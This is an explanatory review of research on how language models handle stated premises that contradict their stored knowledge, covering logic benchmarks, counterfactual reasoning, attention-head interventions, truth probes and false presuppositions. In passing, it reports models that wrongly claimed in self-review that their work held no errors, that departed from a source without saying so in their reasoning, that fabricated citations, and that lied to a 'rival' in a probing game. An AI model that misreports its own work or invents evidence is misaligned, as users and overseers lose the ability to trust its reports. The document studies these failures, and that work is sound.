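Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on CounterLogic and five older sets of problems. They told the models to consider only whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether the premises were true, and to reason step by step. On average, the models answered 72 per cent of problems correctly when the conclusion agreed with their prior knowledge and 58 per cent when it conflicted with it.

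Both figures cover only valid arguments, so every error is a failure to accept a conclusion that follows. This makes the comparison more trustworthy, because a model biased against answering "yes" would do badly on both kinds of argument. But the average gap combines very different results from the problem sets. On CounterLogic itself, the gap in the published scores is only about 4 points. On a set of syllogisms about categories, it is about 27 points, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 87.9 to 28.0 per cent.

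The other four sets had no believability labels, so Joishy and colleagues asked the models which conclusions were true and used the replies as labels. One set had about 15 conflicting problems for every one that agreed. In these sets, the two groups contain different questions, and the conflicting ones may be harder for unrelated reasons. The 27-point gap on syllogisms is therefore better evidence of belief bias than the overall gap of 14 points.

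When Joishy and colleagues replaced the category names in the syllogisms with random strings, such as "nsjf" for "cat", the models were less accurate than when their knowledge agreed with the logic, but more accurate than when it conflicted. This suggests that the gap between those two conditions arises both because knowledge raises scores when it agrees and because it lowers them when it conflicts. A model can therefore seem to reason well on realistic problems partly because it already knows the answers.

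When Joishy and colleagues replaced a single step from p to q with a chain of steps through other sentences, the gap stayed about the same. This suggests that difficulty with long deductions didn't cause the gap.

Negation mattered much more. The gap exceeded 30 points for two forms that involve denying claims, the disjunctive syllogism (which concludes q from "p or q" and "not p") and the destructive dilemma. Joishy and colleagues describe the failure as universal across the nine forms, but this is hard to reconcile with their overall result. If two forms have gaps above 30 and the average is about 4, the other seven must average roughly zero. On CounterLogic, then, the conflict seems to hurt performance almost entirely in a few forms of argument.

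In one of their examples, the prompt states that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles. A small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model was asked whether any cars are not vehicles, and it answered "No". When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", leaving the logic unchanged, the model answered "Yes". Both answers are true of real cars and vehicles, but only the second follows from the premises.

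The wording of the question may partly explain the errors. Joishy and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid phrases like "in this context", so the final question reads like an ordinary question about cars. "Is Paris the capital of France?" was ambiguous in the same way when it followed a sentence with "suppose". The instruction to ignore factual truth should remove the ambiguity, but the question still seems to ask for a fact.

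### Asking about the facts first

Joishy and colleagues suspected that the models could do the logic but that their factual knowledge interfered. Their remedy, Flag and Reason, splits the task into two turns of one conversation. In the first turn, the model answers yes or no to whether the conclusion is factually correct. In the second, it receives the premises and conclusion and decides whether the conclusion follows, regardless of the facts.

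This halved the average gap from 14 to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The largest improvements were on syllogisms. On those that conflicted with the models' knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 99.8 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 65.9 to 97.5. Smaller models benefited less reliably. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 76.1 per cent on the same problems, and GPT-4o mini improved on conflicting syllogisms but got worse on those that agreed with its knowledge.

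The method's success is surprising, since models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments resisted a false sentence more after giving their own answer in an earlier turn. The second question probably explains the difference. Jeripity Venkata asked the same factual question twice, so a model that changed its answer contradicted itself. In Flag and Reason, the second question is about validity, so a model can say that a premise is false and then say that the conclusion follows from it without contradicting itself.

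The benefit disappeared when Joishy and colleagues put both questions in a single prompt, which should have made it just as clear that the second question wasn't about the facts. They conclude that the model has to acknowledge the conflict in a separate step. To see how the reasoning changed, they deleted individual sentences from the models' written reasoning and let the models continue from there. With the ordinary prompt, sentences that recalled facts or expressed uncertainty strongly influenced what came next, while with Flag and Reason, sentences that planned or carried out the deduction mattered more.

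### Rain, deserts and cacti

Unlike syllogisms, most experimental scenarios state that one thing causes another and require the model to combine this with what it knows. Yamin and colleagues, who posed the question about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, tested this with chains of causes. In each prompt, they told the model to assume a causal link and then asked a yes-or-no question about a further effect, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They used four kinds of premise, and the table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

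| How the premise relates to prior knowledge | Assumption | Question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100 |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75 |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50 |
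| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100 for GPT-5 |

The models handled true and irrelevant premises well but did no better than guessing on contradictory ones. According to Yamin and colleagues, the models' answers on contradictory premises sometimes followed the stored fact and sometimes the stipulated one, so the models did not simply ignore the premise. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step made little difference.

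But "no" may not be a mistake in the cactus question. The expected reasoning is that rain enlarges the desert and a larger desert has more cacti. Someone could fully accept the premise and still answer "no", because cacti do well in deserts by surviving on little water, and too much rots their roots. If deserts in the imagined world grow because of heavy rain, they may be wet places where cacti do poorly. The rain might also create new habitat while killing the cacti already there, in which case the answer depends on which effect the questioner has in mind.

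A cautious reader could also object to the question about Timmy, because eating vegetables only when it pours may not make him healthier. In general, if A causes B and B causes C, A doesn't always promote C, because it may also work against C in some other way. A causal premise leaves the model much more to fill in than the Paris question, which has a fairly clear intended answer.

The standard prompt makes this worse. It asks whether the rain "logically" causes cactus growth, allows only a yes or no answer, and ends with "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context." A model that uses background knowledge about heavy rain and cacti is doing what the prompt permits. However, GPT-4o still scored close to 50 per cent with the step-by-step version of the prompt, which omits that sentence.

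Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, is a better test of the objection. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples, which would have taught it the convention of following the stated chain and disregarding everything else. Its accuracy rose to about 90 per cent on premises that add information but barely improved on contradictory premises. Many of the earlier errors on premises that add information may therefore have been differences of interpretation. But if ambiguity were the whole problem, learning the convention should have helped with both kinds of premise.

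Even allowing for the objection, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking were unreliable when a causal premise contradicted their prior knowledge. But a score near 50 per cent overstates how often they failed to accept the premise, because it counts some defensible answers as errors.

### What fine-tuning damaged

Yamin and colleagues trained their small models from scratch on an invented world of entities linked by relations, like who teaches whom and who lives where. The models memorised the individual links and learned to combine them in pairs, until they could answer two-step questions they had never seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions, in which a premise replaced the first link, replaced the second, or was irrelevant.

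The small models first learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned, which happens to be correct whenever the premise replaces the second link, as in the question about Paris and the tower. With more training, they got worse at those questions. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although a third of the fine-tuning examples were of that kind and the models could answer the underlying factual questions before fine-tuning.

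Fine-tuning can make a model forget earlier knowledge, whatever the new task. To test whether this explained the damage, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions. Accuracy reached 100 per cent, so the damage came from learning to override facts. Fine-tuning did similar harm to a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which became less accurate on irrelevant premises, but GPT-4o became more accurate on them.

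The small models did much better when the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the original training. Their accuracy then approached 100 per cent even on their worst type of question, and they learned faster if a special marker preceded each counterfactual example. A model can therefore learn to override one fact while keeping the others. Adding the skill afterwards failed, at least with the amount and variety of fine-tuning that Yamin and colleagues tried.

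In Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, small models also learned to answer "what if" questions about numbers, where no remembered fact got in the way. Each observation followed the rule

y = βx + u

where β is the same throughout a prompt and u is a random disturbance specific to one observation. Suppose the other examples show that β is 3, and one observation has x = 2 and y = 7. Its disturbance is then 7 − 6 = 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 15 + 1 = 16. The models learned to give close to the right answer for sequences that they had not seen. Working out the consequences of a change is evidently within reach of even small models, which suggests that the difficulty in the other experiments lies in the conflict with stored knowledge.

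### Reasoning models on logic problems

The best models have nearly stopped showing belief bias on short logic problems. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked for a one-word verdict on each. They defined belief bias as

Δ = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B each judged at least 99 per cent of the syllogisms correctly and had a Δ below 2 points. All four can reason at length before they answer. The two reasoning models also had almost no gap on CounterLogic's companion set of syllogisms. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested scored 98.6 per cent when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 97.6 per cent when it conflicted, and o3-mini scored 89.7 per cent in both cases.

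Poddar and colleagues report much larger biases for other models, such as 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 28.0 for a Qwen3 "Thinking" model, but these figures mostly reflect a reluctance to call any argument valid. The researchers counted the conclusions of nonsense syllogisms ("some zimons are not glorps") as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, giving it a "belief bias" of 52 points.

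The Qwen3 model accepted only 42.8 per cent of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Even if it ignored content, Δ should be about 30 points, close to the 28 that Poddar and colleagues measured. Its result is therefore no evidence that reasoning models have belief bias. The top four models made too few errors to inflate Δ much in this way.

Some small models still have the bias. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, had a 2026 task on separating logic from content, and its organisers call the influence of content a persistent challenge. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports a large content effect in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and avoids it by having the model translate each argument into formulas for a separate logic program. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on arguments that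 replaced real things with abstract placeholders. It reached 96.34 per cent accuracy, with a content effect of only 2.15 on the competition's scale. Fine-tuning worked here because a model can judge validity without using its knowledge, whereas the questions in Yamin and colleagues' experiments required models to keep some facts and drop others.

### Familiar puzzles and altered physics

Reasoning at length can also lead a model away from a premise. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, took well-known mathematics problems and puzzles and added a condition that changed the answer. In one puzzle, the first pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but the model treated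 this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues call this second pattern input distrust. It is reasonable in ordinary use, because someone who submits a slightly altered textbook problem has often copied it wrongly. In an experiment, the model replaces the stipulated fact, and the experimenter won't notice without reading its reasoning.

To separate misunderstanding a condition from overriding it, the researchers also calculated accuracy using only the cases in which the model's early reasoning reflected the new condition. On altered problems from an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B then scored 49.2 per cent, compared with 59.1 for a related model without the same training in long reasoning. The margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't establish that reasoning made the model worse, but the results do show that a model can understand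 a condition at the start and still not keep to it. In wrong answers, the reasoning tended to drift further towards the original problem's solution as it went on.

These were models from early 2025. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) found a subtler version of the drift in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang described events in worlds with different laws of physics and had each model infer the laws, restate them precisely, make numerical predictions and review its own work. In one world, force equaled mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, had unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models passed the required stages in 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and in none of 15 in Decay World.

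In Decay World, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. In a world where F = mv, for example, a steady push produces a steady speed, so pushing for twice as long moves an object twice as far. In our world, without friction, an object starting from rest would go four times as far. A model that reverts to Newtonian physics will correctly predict that the object goes further but give the wrong distance.

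The models Zhang tested had to infer the laws from observations, so some failures may come from poor inference rather than resistance to a stated premise. Each model also made only five attempts in each world. Still, an experimenter who checked only the direction of the predictions would have concluded that the models had accepted the new laws. When the models reviewed their own work, they wrongly reported no earlier error in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

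Long written answers raise similar problems. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Because each question could have many good answers, a grading model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal steps and checked whether the text supported them. It also checked whether the whole answer stayed faithful to the premise, covered the important mechanisms and respected the constraints of the subject. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11.

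The score combines faithfulness to the premise with several other qualities, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 abandoned a third of the premises. But Wang and colleagues list premise drift, in which an answer reverts to real-world facts, among the persistent faults. For example, an answer can accept at the start that smartphones never caught on and later rely on something that only smartphones made possible.

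By mid-2026, the gap had almost closed for the strongest models on short arguments with a fixed form, but problems remained in calculations and long explanations, which are closer to what scenario experiments require. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and those models may drift less.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that the model has disregarded the prompt's content. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines such reasoning in a related task, where models had to represent a source faithfully even if they opposed its claims. In 65.1 per cent of its reasoning on such sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then answered unfaithfully. When GPT-4o was unfaithful, its reasoning was mostly about the document's structure and never mentioned the departure from its content. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases. An experimenter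 who read the reasoning would have identified most of Claude's departures from the source, but few of GPT-4o's.

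## What happens inside a model when a stated fact and a remembered one compete?

A model's answer often doesn't show whether the model used the premise or its memory, and its written reasoning doesn't always help. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can examine the calculation that produced the answer. Because they need this access, they can only study open models, mostly small ones, and their usual test is again a prompt that names the wrong capital city.

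### One running total

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write this as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

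where x(i, ℓ) is the running total for token i after layer ℓ, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what its feed-forward block adds.

An attention head weights each token up to the current one and mixes information from them, drawing most from the tokens with the most weight. Only attention can move the word "Rome" from the start of a prompt to the end, where the model produces its answer. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and researchers usually treat these blocks as the main store of learned associations, such as the one between France and Paris.

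After the last layer, the model converts the running total at the final position into a score for every token it could produce next. Support for both "Rome" and "Paris" goes into this total, and the model usually gives the answer with the higher score.

### From France to Rome or Paris

Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They disabled one part of the model at a time and measured how the probability of its answer changed.

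In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the vectors for the words in the prompt, such as facts about the country to the vector for "France". Disabling these blocks had a large effect in the early layers and almost none in the late ones. Attention then carries the relation ("capital of") to the final position, followed by the subject ("France"). From about the middle of the network onwards, attention heads at the final position collect possible answers. Some copy "Rome" from the false sentence, and others extract "Paris" from the vector for "France".

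The false sentence contributes to both answers, "Rome" and "Paris", because it mentions France as well as Rome. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely.

Jin and colleagues also tried prompts with two sentences, one naming the true capital and the other a false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true capital 97.6 per cent of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it. An answer that matches a model's memory may therefore have come from the context.

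The split between attention heads that copy and feed-forward blocks that recall facts is only approximate. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that can itself turn a country's name into the name of its capital. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most feed-forward neurons without changing a model's predictions much, and suggests that attention may store more of the model's knowledge than researchers had assumed.

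### Turning heads up and down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for single heads that decide the outcome. For a prompt stating that the capital of Poland is London, they calculated how far each head favoured the stated city over the remembered one:

contribution = h · u(London) − h · u(Warsaw)

Here h is the vector the head adds at the final position, and u(city) is the vector the model uses to score that city. The researchers chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b and multiplied each head's output by various factors.

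The best factor for the memory head was −0.7, which makes the head count against Warsaw instead of just switching it off. Over about 63,000 prompts, the share of answers giving the stated city rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and the share giving the remembered city fell from 43 to 4 per cent. The other adjustments had much smaller effects. Strengthening the in-context head added 12 percentage points to the stated city's share, and strengthening the memory head raised the remembered city's share only to 50 per cent.

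These results are good evidence that the head promotes remembered capitals, but not that reversing it makes the model accept the premise. With Warsaw suppressed, the model could answer London simply because it is the obvious city left. The head's parameters mostly promote geographical words, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it handles geography rather than truthfulness in general. When they made the same change on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, the model gave both the stated and the remembered answers less often and gave more invalid ones.

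Jin and colleagues had a larger effect by removing a small share of the heads instead of adjusting one. To find which heads favoured each answer, they replaced each head's output with the one it produced when the prompt had a placeholder instead of the false capital, and measured how the balance between the stated and remembered answers shifted. Removing the heads that favoured the context raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, averaged over eight models. Removing the heads that favoured memory raised the share of stated answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

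The heads identified using capitals also mattered for other facts, though less. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 42.2 to 74.4 per cent for official languages, and from 37.2 to 50.9 per cent for which country something belongs to.

### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether each head has a fixed job, as the terms "memory head" and "context head" suggest. They used ParaConflict, a set of prompts covering six kinds of fact, in which a false answer appears either in one sentence or in a coherent passage that supports it. For the facts about capitals, they found the four heads in a small Gemma model whose removal most increased the probability of the stated capital in the one-sentence version. The increases ranged from 0.11 to 0.18.

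With the coherent passage, removing two of those four heads had the opposite effect and lowered the probability of the stated capital by 0.17 and 0.13. Heads that had worked against the premise now worked in its favour, although the false fact was the same and only the text around it had changed. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but under Jin and colleagues' definition, a head whose removal helps the stated answer is a memory head.)

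The effects of separate removals also did not add up. With the coherent passage, the remembered capital had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so a later head may behave differently than it did when tested alone.

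Li and colleagues show how one head can do both jobs in a simplified two-layer transformer. They give it one task of recalling facts and another of repeating whatever word followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise gives the stated one. C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the head pays to the stated answer and to the subject of the question, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the stated and the remembered answer. All four belong to the same head. If the first layer stops supplying what the head needs for copying, the head starts recalling facts instead.

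To get around this problem, Li and colleagues run the model twice. They save the outputs of selected heads during an ordinary run, then add scaled versions of those outputs in a second run. When given coherent false passages, the Gemma model originally gave the true answer 0.2 per cent of the time, averaged over the six kinds of fact. Telling it to use its memory raised this to 10.5 per cent, Jin and colleagues' method raised it to 42.4 per cent, and running the model twice raised it to 73.4 per cent. The model had evidently kept the true answer while following the passage, as it should if it is to accept a false fact only temporarily.

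Fouilhé and colleagues did not repeat these interventions on their 31 models, so nobody has checked the roles of individual heads across that many models. To find where in the network the competition is settled, they applied the final scoring step to the running total after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. In every model family, a clear preference for one city appeared only in the second half of the network, which agrees with what Jin and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL.

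### A switch between sources

In scenario experiments, the prompt usually indicates that the model should use the premises. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied how such an instruction takes effect. Their prompts stated a false fact, asked about it, and included either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and gave credit only when the model answered correctly under both instructions.

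Researchers located the effect of the instruction by taking the attention outputs from a run with one instruction and inserting them into a run with the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer. The stated answer only became likely after layer 24, so it seems the model selects which source to use before it retrieves the answer.

They then looked for a single direction in the running total after layer 16 that carries this choice. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the running total, they replace h with

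h − (u · h)u + cu

This replaces the component of h along u with a chosen value c. The model followed the context when c was set to 6 and used its memory when c was set to −6. With the written instruction deleted and guided only by c, the fine-tuned model got 83 per cent of pairs right, compared with 95 per cent with the instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on the task and got 73 per cent of pairs right. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

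If newer commercial models have a similar switch between sources, it could explain why a short instruction changes their answers so much in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. However, the switch might only control whether the model copies a word from the prompt, not whether it accepts a premise.

### Copying without accepting

Nearly all of these experiments ask for a word that the prompt has just supplied. An attention head can copy "London" to the final position without the model treating London as the capital of anything. The smallest Pythia model seems to do this, since it favours "London" even when the prompt includes a statement that the capital is *not* London.

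Other results from Fouilhé and colleagues look more like copying than acceptance. Pythia-2.8b gave the stated answer 29 per cent of the time when the question directly followed the false statement, and 93 per cent when a paragraph about plant cells came between them, though that paragraph gives no reason to accept a claim about Poland. The same paragraph lowered the rate in several Qwen3 and Ministral models, by as much as 38.8 percentage points. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought the rate to between 85 and 97 per cent in every Pythia model.

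A better test requires an answer that isn't in the prompt. Some of Minder and colleagues' questions only appear to do this. In one, the premises are that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London. The question is which country Tunis is in, so the model can still copy "France" from the prompt. Their arithmetic questions are more demanding. Given the premise that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to calculate with it to answer that (5 + 1) / 2 is 4.

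On arithmetic, steering along the direction worked about as well as the written instruction, or better. This is the best evidence from these interventions that the switch affects more than copying. But the fine-tuned model was much less accurate on arithmetic than on the questions it had trained on. Minder and colleagues also report that both fine-tuning and steering work better when the model can copy the answer directly. They leave open how far a model can use a stated fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning, which the question about Paris and the Eiffel Tower requires.

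### Does the model represent the premise as true?

A model that answers "London" might represent "London is the capital of France" as true, as true only within the prompt, or as false. Researchers investigate this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. A truth probe learns a direction w and an offset b from statements labelled true or false, then scores a new statement with vector h as w · h + b.

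Such directions probably exist because they help predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions.

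Truth in the world and truth according to a prompt are different properties, and a single score can't represent both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) draws this distinction and tests whether probes trained on plain facts also identify answers faithful to a supplied passage. The probes did, according to the summary in *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026). But if a passage is accurate, an answer faithful to it is also true in the world, so a probe could pass such a test by tracking either property.

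Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the direction itself. For each statement, they subtracted the model's vector before a false completion from its vector before a true one, once with a passage in the prompt and once without, and calculated the angle between the two differences. Passages that contradicted the model's memory rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the four models the angle kept growing in the later layers.

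This shows that contradiction has a detectable effect inside the model, but the effect is hard to interpret. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51. And since the prompts told the model to support or refute each statement, the true completion of a true statement was always the supporting one. The measured direction may therefore partly reflect that instruction.

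The most direct evidence on pretence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The researchers had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and then scored false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On their scale, ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

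Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the characters' identities every time, but the characters' false beliefs did not score as true on the probe. They did score higher than the matched falsehoods for all 15 characters, so the role had some effect. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training on bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave much more widely, raised the score of some falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

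A model can accept a role and still show a low truth score during role-play. Someone who accepts a premise without believing it should speak and reason from it while still representing it as false in the real world, and the role-playing models at least spoke from their premises. They often withdrew a character's claim when challenged, sometimes while staying in character, which suggests that they were only weakly committed to it.

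The probe may also be measuring how plausible or likely a sentence is rather than whether it is true, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. After fine-tuning, the characters' beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. That could be because the aether is a more plausible falsehood than most.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can mislead when two properties coincide in its training data. In the paper's game, the prompt tells a model whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and the model must report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one.

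He measured how often each probe scored a case where the flag was 1 above a case where it was 0. A result of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranked every pair backwards. For a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal vectors, so the truth could still be read from them. A researcher who saw only the first score could easily conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

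Experiments on stipulated facts face the same ambiguity. For plain facts, the true answer, the likely answer and the answer the model would give are nearly always the same, but they differ when a premise is false. A probe meant to detect whether a model accepts a premise would therefore need training examples in which these answers differ, such as true and false premises followed by questions about both the scenario and the real world.

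Even that probe might detect only a stored copy of the premise. Jayabahu concedes that his may do so, since the prompt states the flag's value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the more general warning that a probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. To show this, an experimenter would have to alter what the probe reads and see whether the model's inferences from the premise also change. If the alteration puts Paris in Italy, for example, the model should place the Eiffel Tower there too.

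## When is rejecting a premise the right response?

Experimenters state false facts on purpose, but most other people who type a false claim into a chatbot are mistaken or misinformed. Someone who asks how much vitamin C to take for malaria could die if the model accepts the premise. Developers therefore train models to correct such claims. The habit may carry over to prompts where the user doesn't want a correction.

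Earlier research suggested that models have trouble acknowledging that a user holds a false belief, even though acknowledging a belief doesn't require agreeing with it. If someone writes that they believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and then asks what they believe, the right reply is to repeat the belief, even though it's false. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* extends the evaluation to nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The weakness was much smaller or absent with some phrasings, so models aren't generally unable to acknowledge false beliefs. The result also doesn't establish that training models to correct false claims caused the weakness.

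### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Some were true, some false and a few mixed. They put each claim into queries at five levels of presupposition. The table shows all five for the malaria claim.

| Level | What the user does | Illustration |
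|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks neutrally | Does vitamin C cure malaria? |
| 1 | Expresses a tentative belief | I think vitamin C might cure malaria. Is that right? |
| 2 | Takes the claim for granted, usually mentioning evidence | Studies show that vitamin C cures malaria. How does it work? |
| 3 | Requests an article or report supporting the claim | Write an article on how vitamin C cures malaria. |
| 4 | Demands such writing with citations or other authority | I need a report proving that vitamin C cures malaria, with journal references. |

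A reply counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on and with it off or minimal. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but with it on, the models still left 26 to 42 per cent of false claims unchallenged across all levels, and 37 to 70 per cent at level 4.

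The level 4 figure probably overstates how often the models accepted false claims as true. A user who asks for an article supporting a claim may want a debating exercise, and a model that writes one has accepted the claim only for that purpose. But the user also demands citations, which weakens this explanation, because a debating exercise doesn't need invented evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two open models had supported false claims. About 12 per cent fabricated evidence outright, almost always at levels 3 and 4.

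In 57 per cent of the 240 cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before supporting the claim. This is the reverse of silent substitution, because the model expresses doubt about the premise but answers as if it had none. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer will be misled.

Reasoning also improved accuracy for different reasons in different models. Qwen 3 8B became 12.5 points more accurate on false claims but 7 points less accurate on true ones, so its gain on false claims came partly from disagreeing more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 12.4 points on true claims and 1.6 on false ones. Researchers need to test both kinds of claim to distinguish a model that is better at spotting falsehoods from one that objects more.

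*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) used only false claims. Its questions, in German, presupposed that a politician had appeared at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, of the centre-left SPD, spoke at the conference of the centre-right CDU. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84 per cent of its replies, Llama 3 8B in 16 per cent and Mistral 7B in 2 per cent. All three models are now old, and the last two were already small by the standards of the time.

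GPT-4o rejected 94 per cent of the claims about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 74 per cent of those about ordinary ones, such as speeches. People use plausibility in a similar way. In Sieker and colleagues' example, a listener who doesn't know what pets a speaker has will more readily accept that she is taking her dog to the vet than that she is taking her penguin.

GPT-4o denied that Klingbeil had given the speech and added that leading politicians seldom speak at a rival party's conference. The denial happened to be correct, but rival politicians do sometimes share a platform, and a model that denied every unusual event would have scored perfectly on this test.

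### News from after training

People use a model for months or years after its training data ends, and true reports from that period can contradict its prior as directly as any stipulation. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google's Gemini 3 had rejected AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025. It responded that he was trying to trick it and that the news articles he offered were fake. Karpathy then realised that he had left its search tool off, and once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

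In January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Gemini confirmed the attack, but ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. ChatGPT's reply took the form that Sieker and colleagues wanted, openly rejecting the question's premise, even though the capture had happened. Single incidents like this don't show how often models make this mistake.

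Whether a model should treat its own ignorance as evidence depends on when the event supposedly happened. Let E be the event and N the fact that the model has no record of it. Then

P(E | N) / P(not E | N) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(N | E) / P(N | not E)]

For a famous event well before the end of training, P(N | E) is close to zero, because the training data would almost certainly have covered it. Having no record is then strong evidence that the event didn't happen. For an event after training, the model would have no record whether or not the event happened, so the last ratio is 1 and the missing record isn't evidence either way.

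A model can still judge an invasion unlikely, but it should say that it can't tell without searching whether one has happened. It has even less reason to doubt the date. People can only use a model after its training data ends, so it should expect a date later than anything in that data.

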